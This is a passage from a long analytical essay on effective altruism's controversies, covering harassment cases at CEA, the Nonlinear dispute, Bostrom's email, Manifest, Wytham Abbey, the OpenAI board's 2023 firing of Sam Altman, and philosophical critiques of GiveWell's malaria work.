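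The boards also found that CEA's Community Health team, which included Wise, had made important though unintentional mistakes. The team had no clear rule for handing a case to a colleague when the accused was a friend, or for telling the boards about a case. The boards considered firing or suspending members of the team but decided against it, and ordered the team to write proper policies.

Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, to protect the women's anonymity. The inquiry covered only this one man and how the team had handled him. Chana Messinger, the team's interim head, also promised an internal review, and CEA's acting chief thought there was about a 70% chance that an outside body would audit the team's general procedures.

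Some readers still judged the case by what they knew of Cotton-Barratt. One who had worked with him wrote that he had failed to understand other people's feelings but was not a manipulator. Another replied that she could learn almost nothing from this praise, because a man who charmed his peers and harassed his juniors would earn it too. She was mostly right. A reference is useful to the extent that someone of bad character would not have received it, so praise from a peer is weak evidence of how someone treats a 22-year-old who needs a job. The movement's leaders had made a similar mistake with Bankman-Fried.

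### A second failure at CEA

CEA had a chance to show that the new policies worked, and it failed. Frances Lorenz, who helped organise its conferences, described this in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026). In 2024 a man unconnected with her work raped her. That November a colleague wrote a long document about people he worked with. It included a sexualised description of the rape, speculation about Lorenz's mental health and an account of asking her out twice. He sent it to CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, and four others. At least eleven of CEA's roughly fifty staff eventually had access to it.

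None of the managers who read the document told her about it. She learned of it from one of the recipients, who asked her to keep that secret. She made a formal complaint nine months after he wrote it, and an outside lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. CEA then proposed to keep the two of them apart in the same small office, suggesting measures such as designated walking paths and assigned meal times. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague left, and CEA paid her a settlement without asking her to keep quiet.

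Robinson apologised without reservation. He said the document had reached CEA as a staff complaint about a colleague's behaviour, which an employer has to treat confidentially, and that managers had concentrated on the complaint and missed the harm described in the rest of the document. Lorenz replied that a document shared with eleven people was hardly confidential. She accepts the investigator's finding that the managers did not knowingly ignore sexual harassment. That clears them of a cover-up, but it is a poor result for an organisation that had rewritten its harassment policy after the last scandal.

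Lorenz still likes effective altruism and works close to it. In October 2026 she and two others began to collect reports of harassment and discrimination, mainly in AI safety. In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (2026) writes that the three want funders such as Coefficient Giving to require the organisations they fund to meet minimum standards. Funders could enforce such standards where CEA can't, because most of these organisations answer only to their funders.

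### Whether it was worse than elsewhere

Nobody knows whether effective altruists harass people more often than comparable groups do. The most direct attempt at a comparison, *EA sexual harassment*, counts three to six of the 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's team handled in 2021 as clearly sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is 0.03% to 0.13% for the year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive reports from roughly 0.6% to 2% of their people each year, and formally investigate about 0.09% to 0.17%.

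These figures don't show that effective altruists behave better than students. A student lives on campus and can go to an office that the university must provide by law, while an effective altruist may meet others at two conferences a year and may never have heard of Wise. If nearly all the complaints came from women, who make up about 31% of the community, the rate among women would be higher than the overall rate, between 0.1% and 0.4%. A better reporting system also produces more reports. *EA sexual harassment* cites Durham University, which rose to the top of British rankings for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier.

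One woman who commented on the comparison had experienced unwanted flirtation at more than half of about ten effective altruism conferences, and at none of about twenty other professional conferences. She reported none of it because each incident seemed small and, since the community was both social and professional, she wasn't sure the men were breaking any rules. Another woman, who worked in Washington, said it was normal there for tipsy older men to grope people at work events, and thought effective altruists dealt with complaints far better.

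Surveys can count cases that were never reported. In a survey of readers of the blog *Slate Star Codex*, 18% of women who identified as effective altruists said they had ever been sexually harassed at work, compared with 20% of other women. For harassment outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. The differences are too small to mean much, and the answers show little about what happens inside the movement because the questions covered a whole lifetime.

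CEA has tried to learn more. In December 2022, Catherine Low and a colleague began a study of the experiences of women and gender minorities. It led to about 40 interviews, but *EA sexual harassment* found no published results from it. A year after the study began, *Announcing surveys on community health, causes, and harassment* invited people, at CEA's request, to answer a separate questionnaire on sexual harassment. To show whether harassment is more common in effective altruism than in a similar field, a survey would have to ask people in both about specific acts within the past year.

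In *On sexism in the effective altruism community*, Lorenz takes the view that the community is neither particularly sexist nor particularly free of sexism. The public evidence about rates is consistent with that view and with several others.

The evidence about how organisations handled complaints is better, and most of it reflects badly on them. Outside lawyers examined two cases at CEA and found serious faults both times. Few employers publish such findings, so even here nobody can say that CEA did worse than an ordinary charity of fifty people. But CEA had a specialist team whose job was to handle complaints well. According to Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, members' trust in CEA was slightly lower than in December 2022, though they were also thinking about FTX.

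### The Nonlinear dispute

Living and working together also caused trouble at Nonlinear, a small charity that helps to start AI safety projects. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, published the accounts of two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled abroad with the charity's founders for little cash beyond living expenses. They said the founders had isolated them, made them financially dependent and pressed them to do illegal things, such as driving without a licence and bringing drugs across a border. They also feared retaliation if they spoke.

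The founders had asked Pace for a week to gather evidence and threatened to sue him for libel if he did not wait. He published anyway. In December they replied with more than a hundred pages of argument and screenshots. They denied mistreating anyone. They said the employees had accepted the arrangement in advance, and that free housing, food and travel made the pay worth far more than the cash alone. They also said Pace had published claims that their messages disproved. Some readers who had believed Pace's account changed their minds. Others thought the reply had corrected details but had not answered the main complaint.

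No court or independent investigator has ruled on the dispute. Both sides agree that the employees lived with their bosses and received most of their pay in kind. This arrangement is risky because an employee who quarrels with her manager may lose her home, friends and wages at once. The rest is still disputed. Pace spent hundreds of hours on his investigation and disclosed that he paid each of his two main sources $5,000. But after months of work, he should have waited the week to see the founders' evidence, because any claims that survived it would have been much harder to dismiss.

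### Nick Bostrom's email

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to make existential risk an academic subject, and founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where Toby Ord and Cotton-Barratt also worked. In January 2023 he published an email he had sent in the mid-1990s to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. In the email he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he believed this, and used a racial slur while discussing how such a statement would sound to others.

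Bostrom called the email disgusting, said that it did not represent his views then or now, and apologised. Critics noticed that he was clearest about the slur. On whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between racial groups, he wrote that it was not his area and that he would leave the question to people who knew more. This may have been honest, but the email he was apologising for had asserted an answer without good scientific support, and readers could not easily tell whether he still believed it.

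CEA condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. Some members thought this was the least CEA could say. Others thought it was unfair to a man who had apologised for an email he wrote as a student. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The university closed his institute in April 2024, but had stopped it from hiring in 2020, long before the email came to light.

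The movement's ideas do not support what he wrote. A person's score on an intelligence test does not affect how much malaria hurts them, or how much their pain matters to an impartial altruist. But a commitment to impartiality does not make a community welcoming, and Black members had reason to ask why some of their colleagues treated the email mainly as a free speech issue.

### Speakers at Manifest

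The same dispute resumed in June 2024, when *The Guardian* reported on Manifest, a Berkeley conference about forecasting and prediction markets (markets for betting on future events). It identified several speakers who had promoted eugenics or claims about race and intelligence. The best known was Richard Hanania, who wrote for white supremacist websites under a pseudonym in his twenties and has since disowned those articles. *The Guardian* linked the event to effective altruism partly through its venue, Lighthaven. The venue's operator, Lightcone, also runs LessWrong and had taken money from FTX that the FTX estate was trying to recover.

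Lightcone's head disputed several details. Austin Chen, one of Manifest's organisers, who later hired Ellison at Manifund, replied that most of the several dozen invited speakers had nothing to do with race, and defended inviting people with unpopular opinions. One attendee wrote anonymously on the EA Forum that they had enjoyed much of the weekend but found it disturbing to meet so many people keen to talk about race and eugenics.

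CEA did not organise Manifest or choose its speakers, but many effective altruists are interested in prediction markets, and plenty of them attended. The report is therefore fair evidence about a social circle that overlaps with the movement, but poor evidence about what the movement's institutions believe.

Chen also overlooks that organisers who want to hear every view have to consider who will stay away. Professional forecasters have good reason to want disagreement, and one objectionable speaker out of dozens is easy to avoid. But when the organisers invite several people who think that some races are less intelligent, members of those races are more likely to stay at home, and the conference loses their disagreement.

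### Wytham Abbey

In 2022, EV used a grant from Open Philanthropy to buy Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house outside Oxford, for about £15 million. It was to be used for conferences and workshops. The purchase became widely known late that year, shortly after FTX collapsed, and critics inside and outside the movement asked how it fit with the movement's attention to the cost of aid such as bednets.

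Cotton-Barratt, who had led the project, explained the reasoning on the EA Forum. He said that workshops had been important in his own career, and that a dedicated venue would allow more of them, with less trouble than renting and perhaps less expense in the long run. He added that EV had not used up the money, because it could sell the house again.

The £15 million spent on the house was about $19.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, which at $5,500 a life would have paid for enough bednets to save some 3,500 people. That comparison exaggerates the cost of the house, because it can be resold. But owning it still cost money, since £15 million invested at 4% would have earned £600,000 a year, and a medieval building needs heating and repairs.

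Other philanthropists also hold meetings in beautiful places, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's villa on Lake Como, which few people call a scandal. But effective altruists ask ordinary donors to give up luxuries, which the foundation does not, and before EV bought its building, nobody had published a comparison with a plainer one.

EV and its funder concluded that the venue was no longer worth its running costs, and EV put the house up for sale in 2024. At the same exchange rate, every £1 million the house lost in value would have bought enough nets to save about 240 lives.

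## The firing of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days some investors and journalists blamed the firing on effective altruists who feared AI, as critics had blamed the movement for the collapse of FTX a year earlier. Three of the four directors who voted to fire Altman have since testified under oath, so their reasons are much clearer now than they were at the time.

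### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, would benefit everyone. It later set up a business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and the directors' duty was to the mission rather than to investors. By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who all worked at the company, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

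Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out at the time that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI a large grant in 2017, and had moved to a think tank at Georgetown University. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of EV's British charity with MacAskill and Beckstead. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora. He knew Dustin Moskovitz from Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, but neither he nor Sutskever is known as an effective altruist.

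Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted Altman out. They announced that day that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and she soon tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

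About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever signed it too. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire all the staff. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left, while D'Angelo remained on the new board with the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

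### How effective altruism got the blame

The directors had not explained their reasons, so other people supplied explanations. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a hostile word for someone who wants AI development to slow down.) Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong and compared OpenAI with FTX, but admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism was to blame, and that its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone.

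Khosla and Armstrong were guessing about motives. The news site Semafor was more careful, charging that effective altruists lacked practical experience and were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes the article, which said that three of the six directors had deep ties to the movement, a number Semafor could reach only by counting D'Angelo.

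Some supporters of the movement also assumed that its ideas had led to the firing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to organisations linked to the movement, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" were. There was reason to suspect a dispute over safety. Many of OpenAI's safety staff had been early adherents of effective altruism, according to *Empire of AI* (2025), and Shear had said publicly that he wanted AI development to slow down. But on his first day in the job, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. His statement was the best evidence available at the time, but it received less attention than Armstrong's guess.

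### The review of March 2024

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They expected his removal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which does not mean that the directors had no good reason to remove him.

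If that summary is right, Armstrong's version is wrong. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the summary warrants caution because OpenAI never published the full report, and a company that sells AI would rather the public heard about a quarrel than about directors worried by its products. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, later testified that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. But Zilis has children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, so she isn't a neutral witness either.

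### What the directors said later

Toner gave her own account on a podcast in May 2024. *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter"* reproduces her main examples. She said that Altman did not tell the board before he released ChatGPT, that he did not tell it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had sometimes lied outright.

Toner's first two examples are weaker than they sound. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for months, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the chatbot to be a sensation, so Altman may not have thought it worth reporting. OpenAI says that the fund was put in his name temporarily, for convenience, and that he had no financial interest in it. Gizmodo quotes Toner's reply that Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any single case, but that after years of this "all four of us who fired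 him" had stopped believing him. Such a pattern is a reasonable basis for losing trust in someone, but it is very hard for an outsider to check.

Better evidence came out of Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces a large part of it. He said he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and that he thought the directors should fire Altman. He said he used a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear.

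Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and several directors left in 2023. This explains the timing better than the rumours that November of an alarming scientific breakthrough. His testimony that Altman was a liar also deserves more weight than most, because he still owned part of OpenAI, thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, and had nothing obvious to gain by saying it.

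The deposition is almost as damaging to the directors. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did the story that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sutskever believed her and did not check. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he said it had not occurred to him. He also could not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them. He called the board inexperienced and the process rushed, though the board's announcement had described it as "a deliberative review process".

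### What the 2026 trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She had worked closely with him, had no known tie to effective altruism, and had wanted him back. She also said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026).

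Toner told the court that the board fired Altman over a pattern in his honesty and resistance to oversight, not a single cause. McCauley described the same concerns and said they mattered more because the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were true, the coup story started inside OpenAI, though it may not yet have involved effective altruism.

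Altman rejected all this. Asked about the testimony against him, he said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). But the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged Musk and the charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his board. Four people who worked with him have sworn that he lied to them or misled them, and two of them have no known connection to effective altruism.

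### D'Angelo's vote

If Altman and Brockman would have voted to keep Altman, removing him required the votes of all four other directors. Toner and McCauley had only two of those votes. Sutskever had worked with Altman for eight years and did not need the movement's ideas to distrust him. D'Angelo was an experienced chief executive with no obvious wish to hold back AI, and his own company sold access to chatbots.

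D'Angelo also took an active part in the firing. Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked him for the memo, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether Sutskever had screenshots. Toner says D'Angelo had stopped believing Altman, as had the other three directors in the majority. When the two sides negotiated a new board, D'Angelo was the only member of that majority who stayed, which would have been odd if OpenAI's staff and investors thought he had joined an ideological plot.

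His vote doesn't clear the other two completely, because theirs were just as necessary. Perhaps two retired bankers in the same seats would have heard Sutskever's complaints, looked at OpenAI's valuation, and told Altman to communicate better. Someone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic will tolerate less dishonesty from the person building it, so the movement's ideas may well have made the firing more likely.

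There is good evidence that safety mattered to the directors, although WilmerHale's finding seems to point the other way. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a colleague thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Toner said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing. In court, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct did not help with any grand goal, including safe AGI, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

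These complaints are about honesty and safety at once. A director who suspects that the chief executive misreports safety reviews need not think that any particular product is dangerous, or want the company to slow down. She only has to notice that she can no longer tell. So WilmerHale could be right that no product worried the board, and McCauley could be right that safety raised the stakes. (The GPT-4 Turbo example is also a good illustration of the board's carelessness, since Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.)

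Toner and McCauley's concern for safety was already part of OpenAI's mission when they joined the board. The founders had committed OpenAI in 2015 to making AGI benefit everyone, and the 2019 restructuring that let the company raise capital left the board responsible for that mission. Every board member was meant to care about safety, whether or not they were an effective altruist.

### How it became a fight about safety

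Whatever started the quarrel, people on both sides soon treated it as a test of how much safety should count. Effective altruism had become an embarrassment at OpenAI even before the firing. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, and Altman wanted her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her. According to McCauley, Altman misled another director about McCauley's view on whether Toner should go. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that a couple of days before the vote to fire Altman, executives had discussed Toner in an online channel that Sutskever could read, and had talked about the need to shed the company's associations with effective altruism.

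After the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembers her putting it even more bluntly. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

Her answer is defensible as a general statement about charities, because a charity exists for its purpose and sometimes serves it best by closing. But it was a poor judgement about that weekend, because OpenAI's researchers would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have overseen them.

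That same weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalls Toner as its strongest supporter, though he doesn't know who approached whom. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer emphasized that Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, where Toner once worked.

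Critics may reasonably find the call about a merger with Anthropic uncomfortable. But it took place after the vote to fire Altman, and no evidence has emerged that anyone planned a merger beforehand. In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The directors had just lost most of their executives' support, and they could have thought of Anthropic without any influence from effective altruism.

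### What is left of the charge

The testimony contradicts the claim that effective altruists seized OpenAI to slow AI down, but it supports the criticism that all four directors handled the firing badly. They relied on Murati's evidence and put her in charge without making sure she would support them. They did not hear Altman's side. They then failed to explain themselves to the staff, to Microsoft or even to Shear, whom they had chosen. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

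Semafor was therefore right about the board, but inexperience is a weak argument against effective altruism in particular, because D'Angelo, who had far more experience running companies than the other three, voted with them. The movement still bears some responsibility for who sits on the boards its donors help to fill, and people who worry about catastrophic AI had years to prepare for such a dispute.

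Critics also made nearly opposite complaints about the two companies. In 2018 several leading effective altruists heard that a young founder was dishonest and gave the warning too little weight. In 2023 Toner and McCauley, who both had ties to the movement, heard something similar about another founder and acted on it. It would be unfair to blame the movement both for discounting the first warning and for heeding the second. Criticism of the second case should focus on how Toner and McCauley acted.

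Unlike Khosla, Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* treated the outcome as a victory for very rich people over a nonprofit whose decision they disliked. The two readings are compatible, since a board can make a decision it has every right to make, handle it clumsily, and then lose because investors and staff oppose it.

Effective altruists tend to judge actions by their results, and by that standard the firing went badly for anyone who wanted closer oversight of OpenAI. Altman returned with a friendlier board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 the company dissolved her team. It might have done so anyway, but Toner and McCauley were no longer on the board to object.

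## Objections to the movement's approach to global poverty

Some critics of effective altruism, several of them philosophers, object to its work on poverty itself. Many people who blame effective altruists for Bankman-Fried, or for the chaos at OpenAI, have no objection to handing out bednets. The objections to the poverty work matter more than the scandals to anyone deciding where to give, because they would hold even if everyone in the movement had behaved impeccably.

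### Wenar on harm and accountability

In March 2024 *Wired* published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" by Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford. Wenar had complained long before, in *What we owe to distant others*, that moral theorists rely on simple assumptions about how the rich can help the poor. He now made the same complaint about the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Leif Wenar's Criticisms of Effective Altruism* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes two of his examples. People have fished with nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, which depletes the fish that others eat. Bandits have killed people guarding the cash that a charity called New Incentives hands out in Nigeria. Wenar said that donors would not find these harms on the front page of an evaluator's website, and that evaluators sometimes left them out of their calculations.

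Wenar compares aid to medicine and does not say that it never works. Doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects, he writes, and giving money to aid can be admirable, but nobody in aid should say that "all they’re doing is improving poor people’s lives". A commenter quotes the passage under the economist John Quiggin's blog post *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* (John Q, 2024).

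Wenar's deeper objection is that donors aren't accountable to the people they affect, which the comparison with medicine helps to explain. A patient can ask about the side effects, refuse the drug or sue the doctor. If bednets ruin a fishery, the fishermen can't vote the donors out or claim compensation, and most of them will never learn who the donors were. A warning on GiveWell's website would not help them much, because the people who read it are donors. Pettigrew agrees with Wenar that evaluators should publicise harms and count them, but is more sceptical that this lack of accountability makes the whole approach wrong.

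In an EA Forum discussion, *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, GiveWell replied that its research already allows for side effects, that most or all of the information Wenar used was on GiveWell's website, and that parts of his essay were misleading or inaccurate. Whether the omissions matter depends on how GiveWell gets its figures and how large the harms would have to be to change them.

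### How GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life

Charities used to quote much lower prices for saving a life. GiveWell (2017) reproduces a claim by the charity Nothing But Nets that a $10 net can save a life, so that $100 saves ten. This claim assumes that every net saves a child who would otherwise have died.

GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) works through a more realistic case, in which the charity Malaria Consortium gives young children in Nigeria preventive medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. In a 2024 estimate, GiveWell put the cost of saving a life this way at about $3,000. The main steps are:

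- One monthly course costs $1.37 and a child receives 4.4 courses on average, so a season's protection costs about $6. A gift of $3,000 protects about 500 children.
- About 70% of malaria deaths happen in those months, and the medicine reduces deaths by 46%. Multiplying the two suggests that it prevents about 32% of the malaria deaths these children would suffer in a year.
- To save one life, then, about three of the 500 children would have to die of malaria that year without the medicine.
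- GiveWell also adjusts for what other funders would have done if the donor had kept her money.

The cost of saving a life is an estimate, because nobody can identify which children would have died without the medicine. It depends particularly on the death rate. If only half as many children would have died, the cost doubles from $3,000 to $6,000. Because the same medicine saves fewer lives where malaria is rarer, GiveWell makes a separate calculation for each funding opportunity instead of giving a charity one permanent score (GiveWell, 2021).

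GiveWell then compares the programme with handing out cash. According to its account of this benchmark, updated in September 2026, GiveWell assumes that recipients live on $2.15 a day, and it may fund only programmes it expects to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as cash.

The benchmark partly answers Wenar's point about power. Cash lets poor people decide what they need, and GiveWell chooses medicine or nets over cash only when it thinks they will do far more good. But GiveWell also decides how to weigh saving a child's life against raising a family's income, so people whom the recipients can't remove still make the final judgement.

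### Whether the harms could cancel the benefits

The largest grant in GiveWell's history is a good test: $276 million, announced with Coefficient Giving in August 2026, for the Against Malaria Foundation to distribute nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, reports that the money should pay for 92 million nets over three years and avert 67,000 deaths. Malaria kills roughly that many people in the country each year, since GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* puts deaths worldwide at about 600,000 a year and the Congolese share at 11%.

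Dividing $276 million by 67,000 gives about $4,100 per death averted. A $1 million grant buys about 333,000 nets and, at that rate, averts 243 deaths. The programme would have to cause 243 deaths, or one for every 1,370 nets, to cancel the benefit. If GiveWell has overestimated the benefit by a factor of two, 121 deaths would cancel it, or about one for every 2,700 nets.

Suppose that people use 5% of those nets, or 17,000, for fishing. These nets protect nobody from mosquitoes, so a model should not count them as protecting anyone. The fishing would cancel the good done by the other nets only if it killed one person for every 69 nets used for fishing, which would be a very high toll.

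Some people do fish with bednets. John Q at first called the example far-fetched, then corrected his post when a commenter linked to a news report and a scientific article about it. He still thought it a "pretty weak reed" for a case against a programme that had saved millions of lives. He also pointed out that a charity that gave the villagers proper fishing nets might damage fish stocks more. GiveWell had discussed the problem years before Wenar wrote, but missed a chance to direct readers to that discussion in its reply to *Wired*.

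GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 24* (2026) explains that New Incentives gives small sums of cash to caregivers who bring their children for routine vaccinations. Moving cash through northern Nigeria is dangerous, and bandits killed two guards. At $5,500 a life, the top of GiveWell's range for its recommended charities, about $11,000 would save two other people, and GiveWell has granted more than $200 million for vaccination. That is no consolation to the guards' families. The deaths should be reported plainly, and they are a reason to pay for better security but not to stop vaccinating children.

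Wenar also recommends a test in which donors imagine the people dearest to them suffering the harms of an aid project. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that this test leaves out the children who die if nobody sends bednets. He compared it to discouraging vaccination by publicising rare side effects. His objection is sound, because a donor who pictures her own daughter harmed by a bednet should also picture her catching malaria without one.

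In his *Open Letter to Young EAs* (2024), Wenar answered his critics and argued, among other things, that donors claim too much credit, since many other people help develop, make and deliver a bed net. Chappell replied that the philosopher Derek Parfit had already exposed this mistake in *Reasons and Persons*. If a child survives only because a donor paid for a net, a factory made it and a nurse delivered it, the donor's decision made the difference between life and death. Crediting her with only a third of the life saved would understate how much her decision mattered.

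But Chappell accepts a sensible version of Wenar's worry, that people who act together should count their joint effect only once. Coefficient Giving (2026) and GiveWell each called the $276 million grant its largest ever, although Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of it and GiveWell $64 million. Anyone adding up the two organisations' achievements could easily count the same 67,000 lives twice.

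Chappell also complained that Wenar had dismissed his criticism as "extreme" instead of answering the point about inaction. Wenar's defenders focused on honesty. The commenter on John Q's post argued that a serious analysis needs good evidence about costs as well as benefits, and that the movement's advocates often show no interest in the costs. That is unfair to GiveWell, where Wenar found much of his material, but fairer as a criticism of the movement's advertising. One reader in the EA Forum discussion observed that GiveWell's summaries next to the donation button sound much more confident than its detailed pages. Another asked what GiveWell should do instead of giving its best estimate. GiveWell could easily give a range and mention the worst known harms.

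Wenar's arithmetic about aid in general is weaker than his examples. He mocked MacAskill for writing as if aid deserved credit for the rise in sub-Saharan life expectancy from 36.7 years in 1950 to 56. MacAskill's wording did leave him open to this criticism. But John Q replied that if all the aid since the end of colonial rule, nearly $1 trillion, had added just one year to African lives, it would have bought at least a billion years of life for about $1,000 each. Health services in rich countries will pay $50,000 or more for a year of life.

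### Institutions and local movements

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, objects to ranking aid organisations by measured effect at all. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she argues that funding follows the rankings, so organisations change their missions to suit the measurements, and those that can't lose funding. She saw this mainly in animal advocacy, where she says the evaluators act as "king-makers" and activists keep quiet for fear of offending funders. She grants that many effective altruists are sincere, but thinks the movement has succeeded mostly because it doesn't threaten the political and economic institutions that cause some of the suffering it tries to relieve.

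In 2023 Crary, Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen published a collection of essays, *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, that developed this case. Crary (2024) also drew on Wenar. She added a point about randomised trials, in which researchers give a programme to some people or villages chosen by lot and compare them with the rest. Aid experts, she wrote, had known before effective altruism existed that such trials don't guarantee success in real life.

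A strong objection is that donors who support only what trials can test may keep replacing bed nets every few years and never help build a government that could do the job itself. Researchers can test nets by giving them to half the villages in a district and counting the deaths, but they can't run a similar trial of an honest health ministry. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, points to South Korea, which escaped poverty through economic growth rather than charity.

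Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, replies that effective altruists should support systemic change if the evidence favours it over bed nets, as MacAskill also says, and that critics have no basis for preferring it if the evidence doesn't. Chappell adds that evidence can include history as well as trials, so someone who thinks civil rights activism greatly improved society can cite its record in favour of similar activism today. If a preference for measurable results does harm, people trying to do the most good have a reason to correct for it.

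Crary, Adams and Gruen claim that effective altruists' methods cannot address "historically sedimented structural injustices" because nobody can quantify those injustices. Chappell notes that effective altruists make rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, which is hardly easier, and asks why they couldn't do the same for racism. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan put the difficulty better in 2015 when she asked for the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Chappell answers that if you have no idea whether a revolution would make things better, you have little reason to start one.

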